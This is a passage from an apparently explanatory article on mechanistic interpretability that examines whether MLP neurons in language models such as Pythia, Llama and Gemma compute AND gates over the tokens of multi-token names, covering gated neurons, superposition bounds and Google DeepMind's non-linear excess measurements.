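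a = σ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_in · x

In SwiGLU, the version used in the Llama and Qwen models, σ is SiLU (also called Swish), which multiplies g by its sigmoid. Google's Gemma models use GeGLU, where σ is GELU. Shazeer's experiments showed that gated layers improve performance, but the theoretical reasons "remain poorly understood", according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). Nobody has shown that the advantage comes from computing ANDs.

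Multiplication is still a natural way to compute an AND. Let the gate weights be J and the other input weights M. For "Michael Jordan", g and u are both 1, so the output is SiLU(1) × 1 = 0.73. The output is 0 for "Alexis Jordan", where u is 0, for "Michael Phelps", where g is 0, and for "Tim Duncan", where both are 0. The neuron needs neither a bias nor σ, since the plain product g · u is 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for the other three names.

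Writing the plain product in another way shows how it relates to the original gate:

g · u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

As before, g + u is the dot product of the residual stream with M + J. For the full name, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. For a half-match, both terms are ¼, so they cancel. The second term therefore removes the response to one token alone, as the threshold does in a ReLU neuron.

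Unlike a ReLU neuron with a well-placed threshold, a gated neuron rarely outputs zero on a half-match. When "Alexis Jordan" opens the gate, any noise in u passes through to the output. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the output is typically about a quarter as large as the response to the full name. These errors are positive as often as negative, so they average out to roughly zero. When neither token is present, both factors are usually small, and their product is even smaller.

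A gated neuron also works better when attention is weak. If the contribution from "Michael" falls by half, so does the output, whereas a ReLU neuron with a threshold of 1.5 would output zero.

A plain product has a weakness, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. If g and u are both −3, the product is 9, the same as when both are 3. SiLU largely solves this by shrinking negative gate values. With SwiGLU, the output is about 8.6 when both inputs are 3 and about 0.4 when both are −3.

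Gated neurons can also have strongly negative outputs, which ReLU and GELU neurons cannot. When g is large and positive and u is large and negative, the neuron subtracts its output weights. One gated neuron could therefore add an output after "Michael" and subtract the same output after a different first name.

Trained SwiGLU models also depend on how strongly the gate opens, not just on whether it opens. In *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), suppressing the gate's large positive values made these models worse. Models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at high values did about as well as SwiGLU models during training, so the dependence may result from training with SwiGLU rather than being necessary for language modelling.

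### Thresholds without a bias

A ReLU-style threshold needs a constant to subtract from the sum, but many gated models have no bias in their MLP layers to supply one. Shazeer left biases out of his transformer layers, and the Llama and OLMo families have none. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) describes ReLU as a gate that opens abruptly at zero and SiLU as one that opens gradually around zero. One matching token already pushes the weighted sum above zero, so the neuron needs something other than a bias to move the switching point if it is to compute an AND.

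A bias is equivalent to a weight on an input that is always 1. Any direction in the residual stream that is present at a constant strength could therefore act as a bias. In the reduced circuit that Google DeepMind extracted from Pythia 2.8B, the start-of-text marker contributes the same vector to every name. Pythia has biases, but in a model without them, a neuron could use such a vector to set a threshold by putting a negative weight on it.

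*Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) describes a direction that can substitute for a bias in Llama. The paper edits models by inserting a detector for a chosen input, and the detector needs a threshold. To provide one, the researchers used Wikipedia text to calculate a direction whose dot product with the model's vectors is nearly the same for every input. It can't be exactly the same, because normalized vectors lie on a sphere and point in many directions. At least one bias-free model therefore has a usable substitute, although the researchers built it.

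The best evidence that training can create such constants comes from attention layers. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that a few extremely large values inside language models act as implicit biases in attention. A version of GPT-2 trained with explicit attention biases performed equally well, and the large values disappeared. Bias-free MLP layers could plausibly acquire substitutes in a similar way, but this experiment didn't test that.

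Some tasks still need a threshold even when a layer multiplies its inputs. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) studied layers that use the plain product with no σ. They trained one to decide whether an image of a handwritten digit was similar enough to a target, or to the target's negative. A bias helped greatly, because the model had to turn a degree of similarity into a yes or a no. Without a bias, it learned patterns that didn't generalize. A product can pick out the right pair of tokens for a name without a bias, but a firm cut-off between strong and weak matches still requires a constant.

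### What trained gated neurons read

Pearce and colleagues also found a learned AND in a six-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. A feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. A negation and a feature that would otherwise promote negative words must both be present to activate it, and neither input has much effect alone.

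The mathematics matches the difference of squares above. The interactions behind this feature have one large positive component (weight 0.62) and one large negative component (weight −0.66). A sentiment feature alone activates both about equally, so they cancel. Adding a negation strongly activates the positive one. These two components alone predict the feature's activation fairly well (correlation 0.66). But the researchers say they cherry-picked the example. The feature is also an output of the whole layer, not a single neuron, and its inputs aren't the two halves of a name.

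*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares the weight vectors of single neurons in twelve larger models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In most neurons, the gate weights and the other input weights are nearly perpendicular, so the neuron reads two distinct directions. A neuron would need two such directions to read "Jordan" with one and "Michael" with the other. But this isn't strong evidence that neurons do so, because random vectors with thousands of entries are also nearly perpendicular.

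Two perpendicular directions can also represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B that promotes the word "well" and that responded most strongly to "Oh" where "Oh, well" was the natural continuation. Both sets of input weights detect whether the model already predicts "well", which they call "double checking". Ignoring SiLU's small negative values, a neuron with identical gate and input weights responds positively to half of all possible inputs. A neuron with perpendicular weights responds positively only when both dot products are positive, which is true for a quarter of inputs, so it detects the concept more selectively.

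Gerstner and Schütze also found a neuron that uses SiLU's small negative values. It normally reduces the model's expectation of "again". On tokens such as "once", where "again" is already a plausible next word, its gate value is slightly negative and it reinforces "again" instead. Gurnee and colleagues had asked for examples like this when they treated GELU as essentially a ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze took all their case-study neurons from OLMo's last few layers and chose ones they expected to be interpretable, so these neurons are a poor guide to the early-layer neurons that assemble names.

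Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied highly active gated neurons. SiLU and GELU return large positive inputs almost unchanged, so the output of these neurons is close to g · u. When g and u are of similar size, the output rises fastest along w_in + w_gate. In the name example this is M + J, the same direction a ReLU gate would have as its input weights. If u is large and negative instead, the neuron is selective for w_in − w_gate. Measurements on 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly agreed, although none of those layers was early.

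The same researchers tested neurons in the first six layers on 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". For each phrase, they collected examples of the full phrase and of each word without the other, and chose the single neuron that best separated the full phrase from either word alone. They also searched a large sample of web text for the passage that activated that neuron most strongly, and checked whether it contained the phrase.

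| Model | Average AUROC of best single neuron, by layer | Strongest example contains the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (routed neurons) | 0.87–0.96 | 20.1% |

The high AUROC scores show that many early neurons carry information about both words, but they don't show that the neurons are AND gates. AUROC measures only whether complete phrases rank above incomplete ones. A neuron that simply added its inputs would output 2 for a complete phrase and 1 for an incomplete one, so it would also get a perfect score.

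The last column is stronger evidence against the idea of a dedicated gate. In Gemma 3 4B, no chosen neuron responded most strongly to the phrase it had been chosen for. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, only about one in five did. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to eight of 128 small MLPs in a layer. The 128 MLPs have about 90,000 neurons in total, compared with 10,240 per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that having so many more neurons lets a model devote some of them to rarer phrases.

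## Why one neuron cannot serve many names cleanly

A dedicated gate for every familiar name would take far more neurons than a model has. Pythia 2.8B has 10,240 neurons in each layer and 327,680 in total. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's, allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Most of these pairs are meaningless, but Gurnee and colleagues think GPT-3 probably stores facts about more people than it has neurons (about 5 million), and people's names are only some of the multi-token phrases in text. Even the 1,500 athletes that Google DeepMind studied would take up about 15% of a layer if each had a separate neuron. The average neuron therefore has to respond to several names, which a neuron with a single threshold cannot do cleanly.

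### The false match

With p and c again standing for the contributions of the previous and current tokens, and θ for the threshold, the pre-activations z for two basketball players are

z(Michael Jordan) = p(Michael) + c(Jordan) − θ

z(Tim Duncan) = p(Tim) + c(Duncan) − θ

Swapping the surnames leaves the total unchanged:

z(Michael Jordan) + z(Tim Duncan) = z(Michael Duncan) + z(Tim Jordan)

If the neuron fires on both real players, both terms on the left are positive, and so is their total. The terms on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must be positive, which means the neuron also fires on "Michael Duncan", "Tim Jordan" or both. Google DeepMind gave this as a reason why a model can't build a good "baseball neuron" just by adding up the token directions of every baseball player.

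For example, suppose the threshold is 1.9 and the four tokens contribute different amounts.

| Name | Previous token | Current token | Sum | Pre-activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Tim Duncan | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Michael Duncan | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Tim Jordan | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −0.2 |

The neuron responds three times as strongly to the false match "Michael Duncan" as to either real player. Raising the threshold to 2.1 makes this worse, because the neuron then fires on "Michael Duncan" but on neither real player. If all four tokens contribute equally, the neuron responds equally to all four names. No choice of weights can make both false matches weaker than the average of the two real names.

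If a neuron fires on n names that have no tokens in common, every pair of those names forces at least one false match, so there are at least n(n − 1)/2 in total. That minimum is 45 for ten names and 4,950 for a hundred. Names that share a token are an exception. A neuron can fire on both Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps without any forced false match, because swapping their surnames gives the same two names. But that neuron would be a poor detector of basketball players, because Phelps was a swimmer.

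A false match does harm only if the phrase occurs in text. A neuron that fires on both "social security" and "prime factors" must also fire on "social factors" or "prime security". "Social factors" is a common phrase and "prime security" is not, so the neuron will make fewer mistakes if "prime" and "security" have the larger weights. Training might favour sharing a neuron between names when the unavoidable false matches are rare.

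### When the proof does not apply

The proof assumes that each token contributes the same amount whatever its partner is. Attention could break this assumption. If the head's attention to "Michael" were half as strong before "Duncan" as before "Jordan", the contribution from "Michael" would drop from 1.2 to 0.6. "Michael Duncan" would then reach the threshold without exceeding it, so the neuron would fire only on the two real players. However, Google DeepMind's reduced circuit for Pythia 2.8B worked almost as well with every attention weight frozen at its average, so for most athletes it doesn't depend on attention varying with the partner token.

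The proof also assumes that the normalizing step divides all four sums by the same number. To stop the neuron from firing on "Michael Duncan" in the example, the step would have to divide that sum by a number about 32% larger than for the other names. A number that depends only on the surname wouldn't help, because using one is equivalent to giving each surname its own threshold, and the proof still works with separate thresholds. Gibson's measurements suggest that GPT-2 Small is close to this case.

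Gated neurons multiply two weighted sums, so they can avoid this limit for two names. For example, one sum could count "Michael" as the previous token and "Duncan" as the current token, while the other counts "Tim" as the previous token and "Jordan" as the current token. "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" each add 1 to both sums, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. The product is 2 × 0 = 0 for "Michael Duncan" and 0 × 2 = 0 for "Tim Jordan". This works less well for more names. With a ReLU as the gate and three names that share no tokens, at least one wrong combination must give a negative output. This is only an arithmetic example, and trained gated neurons may not work this way.

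### Two ways to get the right answer

A model with ordinary neurons can still recognize the right names by adding up several neurons that have different false matches. Adding neurons that all fire on both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan doesn't help, because each such ReLU neuron produces at least as much total output for the false matches, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, as for the two real players. Each neuron therefore has to group Michael Jordan with different people.

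Suppose four neurons, A to D, represent six basketball players, and each player activates a different pair. Each token in a player's name adds 1 to the input of both neurons in that player's pair, and each neuron has a threshold of 1.

| Name | Neurons that fire | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael Jordan | A, B | 2 |
| Tim Duncan | A, C | 2 |
| Larry Bird | A, D | 2 |
| Kobe Bryant | B, C | 2 |
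| Magic Johnson | B, D | 2 |
| Scottie Pippen | C, D | 2 |
| Michael Duncan | A | 1 |
| Michael Pippen | none | 0 |

Each neuron fires on three real players and six wrong combinations. But no two players have the same pair of neurons, so a wrong combination never activates more than one neuron. A neuron in a later layer that adds up these activations and has a threshold of 1.5 would fire for all six players and for none of the 30 wrong combinations. With two neurons per name, ten neurons could serve 45 names and a hundred could serve 4,950.

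Each neuron always writes the same output vector, scaled by its activation. Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen together activate all four neurons once, and so do Tim Duncan and Magic Johnson. The layer's outputs for the first two players must therefore add up to the same vector as its outputs for the other two. This works for a fact that all six players in the example share, such as playing basketball, but the layer can't give each player an arbitrary set of facts. A later layer has to apply another non-linear function to do that.

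The other solution is for an earlier layer to break the additive structure before the shared neuron reads it. In the example with a threshold of 1.9, an earlier neuron could fire on "Michael Duncan" and write a direction that lowers the shared neuron's sum by 0.7, to 1.8, so the shared neuron would not fire. Google DeepMind's "hashing" hypothesis is a general version of this idea, in which early MLP layers give each pair of tokens a representation unlike the sum of the two tokens' representations.

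### How many ANDs a layer can compute

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues asked how far neurons can share the work of computing ANDs. In their "universal AND" task, one layer must compute the AND of every pair of m features, each of which is on or off, with at most s on at once. Each pair must have a readout, a fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations, that is within ε of the correct answer (1 or 0) on every allowed input.

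Their solution gives each neuron a random subset of the features. The neuron has a weight of 1 on each feature in its subset and a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. The readout for "Michael" and "Jordan" is the average activation of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

Suppose a layer has 10,240 neurons, as in Pythia 2.8B, and each reads a random tenth of the features. About 102 neurons then read both "Michael" and "Jordan". If only the previous and current token features are on, all 102 fire on "Michael Jordan", and the readout, which is their average, is 1. On "Michael Phelps", only the tenth or so that also read "Phelps" fire, so the readout is about 0.1. On "Tim Duncan", only those that also read both "Tim" and "Duncan" fire, so the readout is about 0.01. Each neuron has many false matches, but they differ between neurons and mostly average out.

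Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can achieve this for all pairs with about log⁸(m)/ε² neurons. Halving the permitted error ε takes four times as many neurons, while adding features takes very few more once m is large enough. The formula isn't much use for realistic numbers. Counting every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary once as a previous token and once as a current token gives 100,000 features and about 5 billion pairs. Taken literally, with logarithms to base 2 and ε set to 1, the formula gives 5.8 billion neurons, more than one for each pair. It describes how the number of neurons grows, and its large safety margins guarantee that no pair has a large error, whereas the example with 102 neurons gives only typical errors.

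That example also assumes that each neuron reads its chosen features without interference, but there is a lot of interference if 100,000 directions share 2,560 dimensions. A neuron that reads 10,000 random directions will pick up noise from any other active token with a standard deviation of about 2, twice the size of the signal. To keep this noise to 0.25, the neuron can read only about 160 directions. Two tokens chosen at random would then almost never share a neuron. So if a layer of this size works this way, it has to specialize in the pairs that matter.

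When the inputs are themselves in superposition, Hänni and colleagues' theorem requires on the order of √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their abstract gives a larger figure, m^(2/3), which they also need for deep networks, where layers that compute ANDs alternate with layers that clean up the accumulated errors.

Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no bias almost always contains every AND. The readout for a pair adds the neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracts the rest. Someone could therefore find a "Michael Jordan" direction in a layer that has never been trained. They conclude that reading a concept from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it.

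Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied a task closer to names, where the network must compute a chosen list of ANDs and write the answers in superposition too. They prove that a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n of these ANDs, because its weights must specify which pairs are on the list, and n neurons connected to n others have only n² weights. For a layer as wide as Pythia 2.8B's, this limit would be around ten million if the constants hidden in the bound were close to 1. Storing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number of features n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, limit this gap between storing and computing to certain families of yes-or-no tasks and networks of fixed depth.

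Adler and Shavit also came close to this limit with an error-free network that needs about √k · log k neurons for k ANDs, as long as only a few inputs are on at once. Their method depends on how many outputs each input affects. In the simplest case, which they think is the most realistic, each input affects at most the fourth root of k outputs. With a million names, that is about 32 names per token. "Michael" surely begins more well-known names than that, so common first names would need one of their more complicated methods.

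Shared inputs also affect how errors are distributed. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many dimensions a single threshold layer needs to compute such gates from randomly chosen directions. Getting every output right with high probability can take fewer dimensions than making the expected number of errors approach zero, because the layer's rare failures can each involve many errors. For names, a badly placed "Michael" direction might cause errors on many Michaels at once.

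These results show what a network could do, but experiments on what small networks learn in training have had mixed results. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network of 50 neurons that learned to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. It gave each input its own small set of neurons, much like the pairs in the basketball example. The researchers got this solution by training on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily than the usual square. However, the task involved no ANDs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a one-layer network on the universal AND task itself and reports dense circuits, unlike the sparse random subsets in the theory.

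### Shared neurons in Pythia

The best evidence that language models share neurons in this way comes from Gurnee and colleagues' experiments on compound words. They started with the thousand most common two-word sequences in a large text collection and removed those where one word makes the other easy to guess. From the rest they picked 21 whose meaning differs from that of their parts, including "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". For each compound they collected 2,000 short passages ending with it, 4,000 ending with its first word followed by a different second word, and 4,000 ending with a different first word followed by its second word.

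They then trained classifiers, called probes, to recognize the compound from the activations of a few neurons at the last token. For every compound, they found many single neurons that separated the full compound from either half almost perfectly. On this evidence, each neuron could be the dedicated gate in the popular account, but a neuron that only adds its two inputs would also pass this test, as with Shabalin and Piotrowski's scores.

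Running the same neurons on ordinary text gave very different results. One neuron in layer 1 of Pythia 70M fires on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated sequences. If this neuron's input is approximately a sum, the false-match proof implies that it must also fire on "International factors" or "prime Coven". Neither phrase is likely to appear often, so the false match would do little harm to the model's performance.

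The usual method of interpreting a neuron by looking at the text that activates it most strongly would have missed all this. When Gurnee and colleagues tested this neuron on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the token "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for Gemma 3 4B fit this pattern.

"Social security" is Gurnee and colleagues' clearest example of neurons working together. They found three neurons in one layer that respond to the phrase and mostly ignore its separate words. Each also responds to many other things, some more strongly than to "social security", but the sum of their activations separates the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed. The paper shows similar examples for all 21 compounds in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

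Compounds suit this arrangement because they exclude one another. A token can't complete both "social security" and "prime factors", so a threshold can easily separate the strong total for one compound from the weaker totals for the others. Features that often occur together are harder to combine, because a neuron must then distinguish one feature from two.

Individual neurons do seem to matter as units, which is evidence against another explanation, that the model stores compounds in arbitrary directions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 most informative neurons in early layers of Pythia 1B with the 50 most informative directions in a randomly mixed version of the same activations, and the neurons identified the compounds better. The researchers warn that this test was also fairly easy, because it used only the full compounds and their halves.

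It is less clear how many neurons contribute to each compound. Three are enough to recognize "social security", but more could widen the gap between it and everything else, which would help later layers. Probes with more neurons improved steadily up to a point and then stopped, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses. Hänni and colleagues expect heavy sharing of neurons to spread each feature over many of them, and doubt that networks relying on such sharing have many features confined to one or a few neurons.

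### What the weights of early layers suggest

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. They started with an idealized case where n mutually exclusive features share two dimensions, as evenly spaced points on a circle. To read one feature without its neighbours, a neuron needs large weights and a negative bias that cancels the overlap. Going from five features to 20 increases the required radius of the circle from 1.2 to 4.5 and changes each neuron's required bias from −0.45 to −19.4.

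The researchers then multiplied each neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector in all seven Pythia models. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers tended to have both large weights and strongly negative biases, as expected from the idealized case. The researchers therefore suggested that early layers rely on superposition much more than later ones.

The pattern is weak evidence for shared neurons in particular. The idealized case has crowded inputs but one neuron for every feature, so no neurons are shared. A dedicated AND gate would also benefit from large weights and a large negative bias, because they make its GELU behave more like a ReLU. Either a layer of shared neurons or a layer of clean gates could therefore show the pattern, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that something other than superposition might explain it.

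The study is also limited to seven fairly small models from one family, all trained on the same text. Its probes show which neurons carry information about a compound, but the researchers didn't switch those neurons off to see whether later layers depend on them.

### Separating a neuron's meanings

If a neuron responds to many unrelated things, its weights should be a mixture that researchers can take apart. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) separate such mixtures without running the model on any text. Their method, ROTATE, measures how strongly a neuron's weight vector points towards each token in the vocabulary. It then searches for nearby directions that point very strongly towards a few tokens and hardly at all towards the rest. Each time it finds one, it hides those few tokens and searches again, up to 50 times.

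To check the results, the researchers had a language model describe each direction in words and write examples that should or shouldn't activate the neuron. A direction passed if the neuron responded significantly more to the examples that should activate it. They tested 100 random neurons in each of four layers.

| Model and layer | ROTATE | Better of two rival methods | Random baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
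| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

ROTATE does worse in Gemma's layer 4 than in Llama's layer 18. Avrahamy and colleagues suggest this is because early neurons may have more distributed representations, which are harder to separate. The Gemma results don't support this explanation, since ROTATE scores almost the same in both Gemma layers and beats the random baseline by more in the early one. The gap may come from differences between the two models.

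ROTATE has a more basic limitation with names. Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so comparing a neuron's weights with the vocabulary can reveal which current tokens it responds to. But attention has already transformed the directions for previous tokens, so they look different. ROTATE might therefore find "Jordan" and "Duncan" in a shared neuron's weights but miss "Michael" and "Tim".

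*NeuronScope* (2026) instead uses a neuron's activations to write a separate description for each kind of text that activates it. An existing method described one neuron in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B as responding to brand names and trademarks. *NeuronScope*'s more detailed descriptions include names made by blending two or more words and the run-together words common in computer code. Both join several words into one, so the neuron may help assemble words from their pieces, but the descriptions don't show how it combines its inputs.

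A neuron can also look polysemantic when it responds to a word with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that such words distort common measures of superposition. Very few MLP neurons in the models studied distinguish between a word's senses. The highest share was 1.8%, in layer 0 of Pythia 1B. Neurons in that layer receive only the current token, so they can't use context to separate two senses of an identical token. The differences probably come from spacing, capital letters or other variations in the tokens themselves.

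## Whether measured neurons behave as AND gates

The phrase tests of Gurnee and colleagues and of Shabalin and Piotrowski couldn't distinguish an AND gate from a neuron that only adds its two inputs. Distinguishing them requires a measure that equals zero when a neuron only adds its inputs. Google DeepMind applied such a measure to Pythia 2.8B, in the five MLP layers of the effective model.

### Non-linear excess

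Let A mean that the previous token is "Michael" and B that the current token is "Jordan". A neuron's non-linear excess is

excess = E(A and B) − E(A only) − E(B only) + E(neither)

where E is the neuron's average activation over names of each kind. "Michael Jordan" supplies the first term, names like "Michael Smith" the second, names like "Keith Jordan" the third, and all remaining names the fourth.

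The fourth term corrects for the neuron's baseline. Many neurons have an average activation far from zero, so the baseline must be subtracted from each of the other three terms. One of those terms is positive and two are negative, so the baseline ends up with a plus sign. Adding the same constant to every activation therefore doesn't change the excess.

| Neuron | Both | "Michael" only | "Jordan" only | Neither | Excess |
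| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU gate with bias −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same gate with GELU | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | −0.16 | 0.68 |
| The same weights and bias, no non-linear function | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

GELU reduces the gate's excess by about a third. Half of that reduction comes from the small negative output when neither token is present, which doesn't affect how well the neuron separates "Michael Jordan" from inputs with only one of the two tokens.

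### What a positive excess leaves open

An excess above zero is easy to get. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as its input rises. Suppose "Michael" raises a neuron's pre-activation by p and "Jordan" raises it by c, starting from z. If "Jordan" is already present, the neuron starts further up the curve, so "Michael" adds at least as much to the output as it would alone:

σ(z + p + c) − σ(z + c) ≥ σ(z + p) − σ(z)

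Moving everything to the left-hand side gives the non-linear excess, which therefore can't be negative. This holds for every ReLU neuron with positive weights on both tokens, whatever its threshold. A positive excess means that the neuron responds more to the pair than to its parts added together (superadditivity), but the neuron may still activate on half a name.

| Neuron | Both | "Michael" only | "Jordan" only | Neither | Excess |
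| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU, threshold 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU, threshold 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU, weights of −1 on both tokens, bias 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gated product, both sums raised by 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The first two neurons have the same excess, although the first is a clean AND gate and the second gives every half-match a third of its full response. The third neuron fires only when neither token is present, yet it has the same excess as an ideal AND gate. The gated neuron in the last row responds to every input, and its excess of 1 is small compared with its responses.

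Averaging also hides some false matches. If a neuron fires at full strength on "Michael Jordan" and on ten of a hundred other Michaels, the "Michael"-only term is 0.1 and the excess is about 0.9. That leniency suits Google DeepMind's purpose, since its hypothesis allowed each neuron to respond to many athletes. But a high excess doesn't show that a neuron detects only one person.

GELU is convex only for pre-activations between about −1.4 and 1.4, and slightly concave outside that range. A GELU neuron with pre-activations of −2 for the full name, −3 for half-matches and −4 for neither has an excess of about −0.04. This hardly matters for one neuron, but such deviations could add up across the thousands of neurons in a layer.

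Google DeepMind credits then-forthcoming work by Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke with inspiring the measure. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a related kind of AND in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, but tested it by ablation, not by non-linear excess. They found a neuron in layer 3 of Pythia 70M that is active on German text. Later layers continue certain three-token German sequences only if this neuron is active, so they combine "the text is German" with "these tokens have just appeared".

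When the researchers fixed the German neuron at its average value for English text, the model's loss on 189 of these sequences more than doubled. They had selected the sequences for their dependence on the neuron, so the size of the effect isn't typical of German text. They report that the later detectors of the sequences don't correspond to individual neurons. The model as a whole therefore computes something close to an AND without any one neuron acting as the gate.

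The AND also developed late in training. The model learned the sequences early, when removing the German neuron did almost no damage. It then gradually came to depend on the neuron, although its predictions of the sequences barely improved. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the extra condition stops the detectors from partly activating on unrelated text, which would make the AND a way to reduce interference.

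### How much of the AND comes from a neuron's own GELU

If single-step detokenization is right, the neurons that supply the sport should compute the AND themselves, using their own GELUs. A neuron's output isn't enough to show this, because the neuron might only pass on an AND that an earlier layer computed. Suppose an earlier layer has written a "basketball" direction for Michael Jordan, and a neuron in layer 5 reads that direction. Its pre-activation might be 2 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for the other three kinds of name. Its output would then have an excess of about 2, just as a strong AND gate's would.

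Google DeepMind therefore compared each neuron's excess before and after the GELU. The amplifying neuron above has an excess of 2 both before and after a ReLU. For a real AND gate that reads the summed tokens, the excess rises from 0 to 1 with a ReLU, or to 0.68 with a GELU.

The comparison works because the effective model starts from a plain sum. If we ignore the normalizing step, no neuron in MLP layer 2 can have any excess before its GELU. Neurons in layers 3 to 6 also take the output of earlier MLP layers as input, and that input can already contain an excess.

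The calculation, which the researchers repeated for each two-token athlete, went as follows.

1. They pooled the first names and surnames of their two-token athletes, about a hundred of each, and formed every combination. For "Michael Jordan", this gives about 10,000 names with neither token, about a hundred for each half-match, and a single name with both.
2. For every neuron in MLP layers 2 to 6, they calculated the excess before and after the GELU. They kept the neurons in which it increased, and they counted a negative starting value as zero.
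3. They multiplied each increase by the neuron's direct effect on head 20 in layer 16, the attention head that reads the sport, and added up the results. They calculated the direct effect from the weights.
4. They compared this sum with the total non-linear excess reaching the sport readout through that head.

The set of neurons varied by athlete and was not picked by hand. A neuron counted for more if the head responded strongly to its output. If every relevant neuron computed its own AND from the name tokens, the two quantities would be equal, but their median ratio was about 23%. The researchers used the median because one quantity or the other was sometimes zero or negative, which makes a ratio meaningless.

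For a typical athlete, then, more than three-quarters of the excess in the sport score did not come from the GELU of the neuron that delivered it. The name tokens can't have supplied the rest directly, because their direct contributions simply add together and so produce no excess. Most of it must have been present in the neurons' pre-activations. Nanda and colleagues take this to mean that the neurons feeding the readout build on earlier neurons that compute the AND.

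This is strong evidence against a one-step mechanism but weaker evidence against AND gates. A model with a perfect "Michael Jordan" gate in layer 2 and a series of amplifiers in layers 3 to 6 would also have a low ratio. In a circuit that begins with a sum, the excess starts mainly in the neurons' non-linear functions. The test locates much of that non-linear computation upstream of the neurons that output the sport, but it doesn't measure how closely the upstream neurons approximate AND gates or how many of them contribute.

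The 23% could come from a few neurons that compute nearly all of their own excess or from many that each add a little to what they receive, so it does not mean that 23% of neurons are gates.

### Doubts about the 23%

Google DeepMind expressed several reservations about this experiment. The excess is already a difference between differences, and the test takes another difference between its values before and after the GELU, so small errors can add up. The term for the full name also rests on one name per athlete, while the other terms are averages. These are good reasons not to rely on the exact figure, or on the ratio for any one athlete. They matter less for the overall result, because the GELU's contribution was well below the total for athletes in general.

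Counting a negative starting excess as zero (clamping) is more debatable. The team did it because many neurons had a negative excess before the GELU, which then set all their activations close to zero. Without clamping, such a neuron would register a large increase while contributing almost nothing. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation is −3 for the full name and −1 for every other name, its excess rises from −2 before the GELU to about 0.15 after it. The unclamped increase is about 2.15, but later layers receive an excess of only about 0.15.

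The researchers worried that clamping might miss AND gates that rely on GELU's negative outputs. They tried to allow for this, but no ratio rose close to 1. Clamping also doesn't remove such a gate from the count. If the gate reads the summed tokens directly, its starting excess is zero, so clamping changes nothing, and its negative outputs still count towards its excess after the GELU.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* describes a neuron in Pythia 1.4B whose negative pre-activations carry information. The neuron separates words such as "for" and "the" by giving them negative pre-activations of different sizes. In eight of the ten token pairs it separated most strongly, both values were negative. This makes negative-side gates more plausible, but it doesn't show that the test missed any.

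The most serious reservation is about the choice of method. The researchers repeatedly reconsidered how to set up the experiment, which neurons to filter out and how to combine the results, and they describe many of these choices as subjective. If another reasonable choice had given a ratio of 80%, the conclusion would instead have been that most neurons compute their own ANDs. The researchers say the results were robust to such choices, but they call the evidence for this anecdotal.

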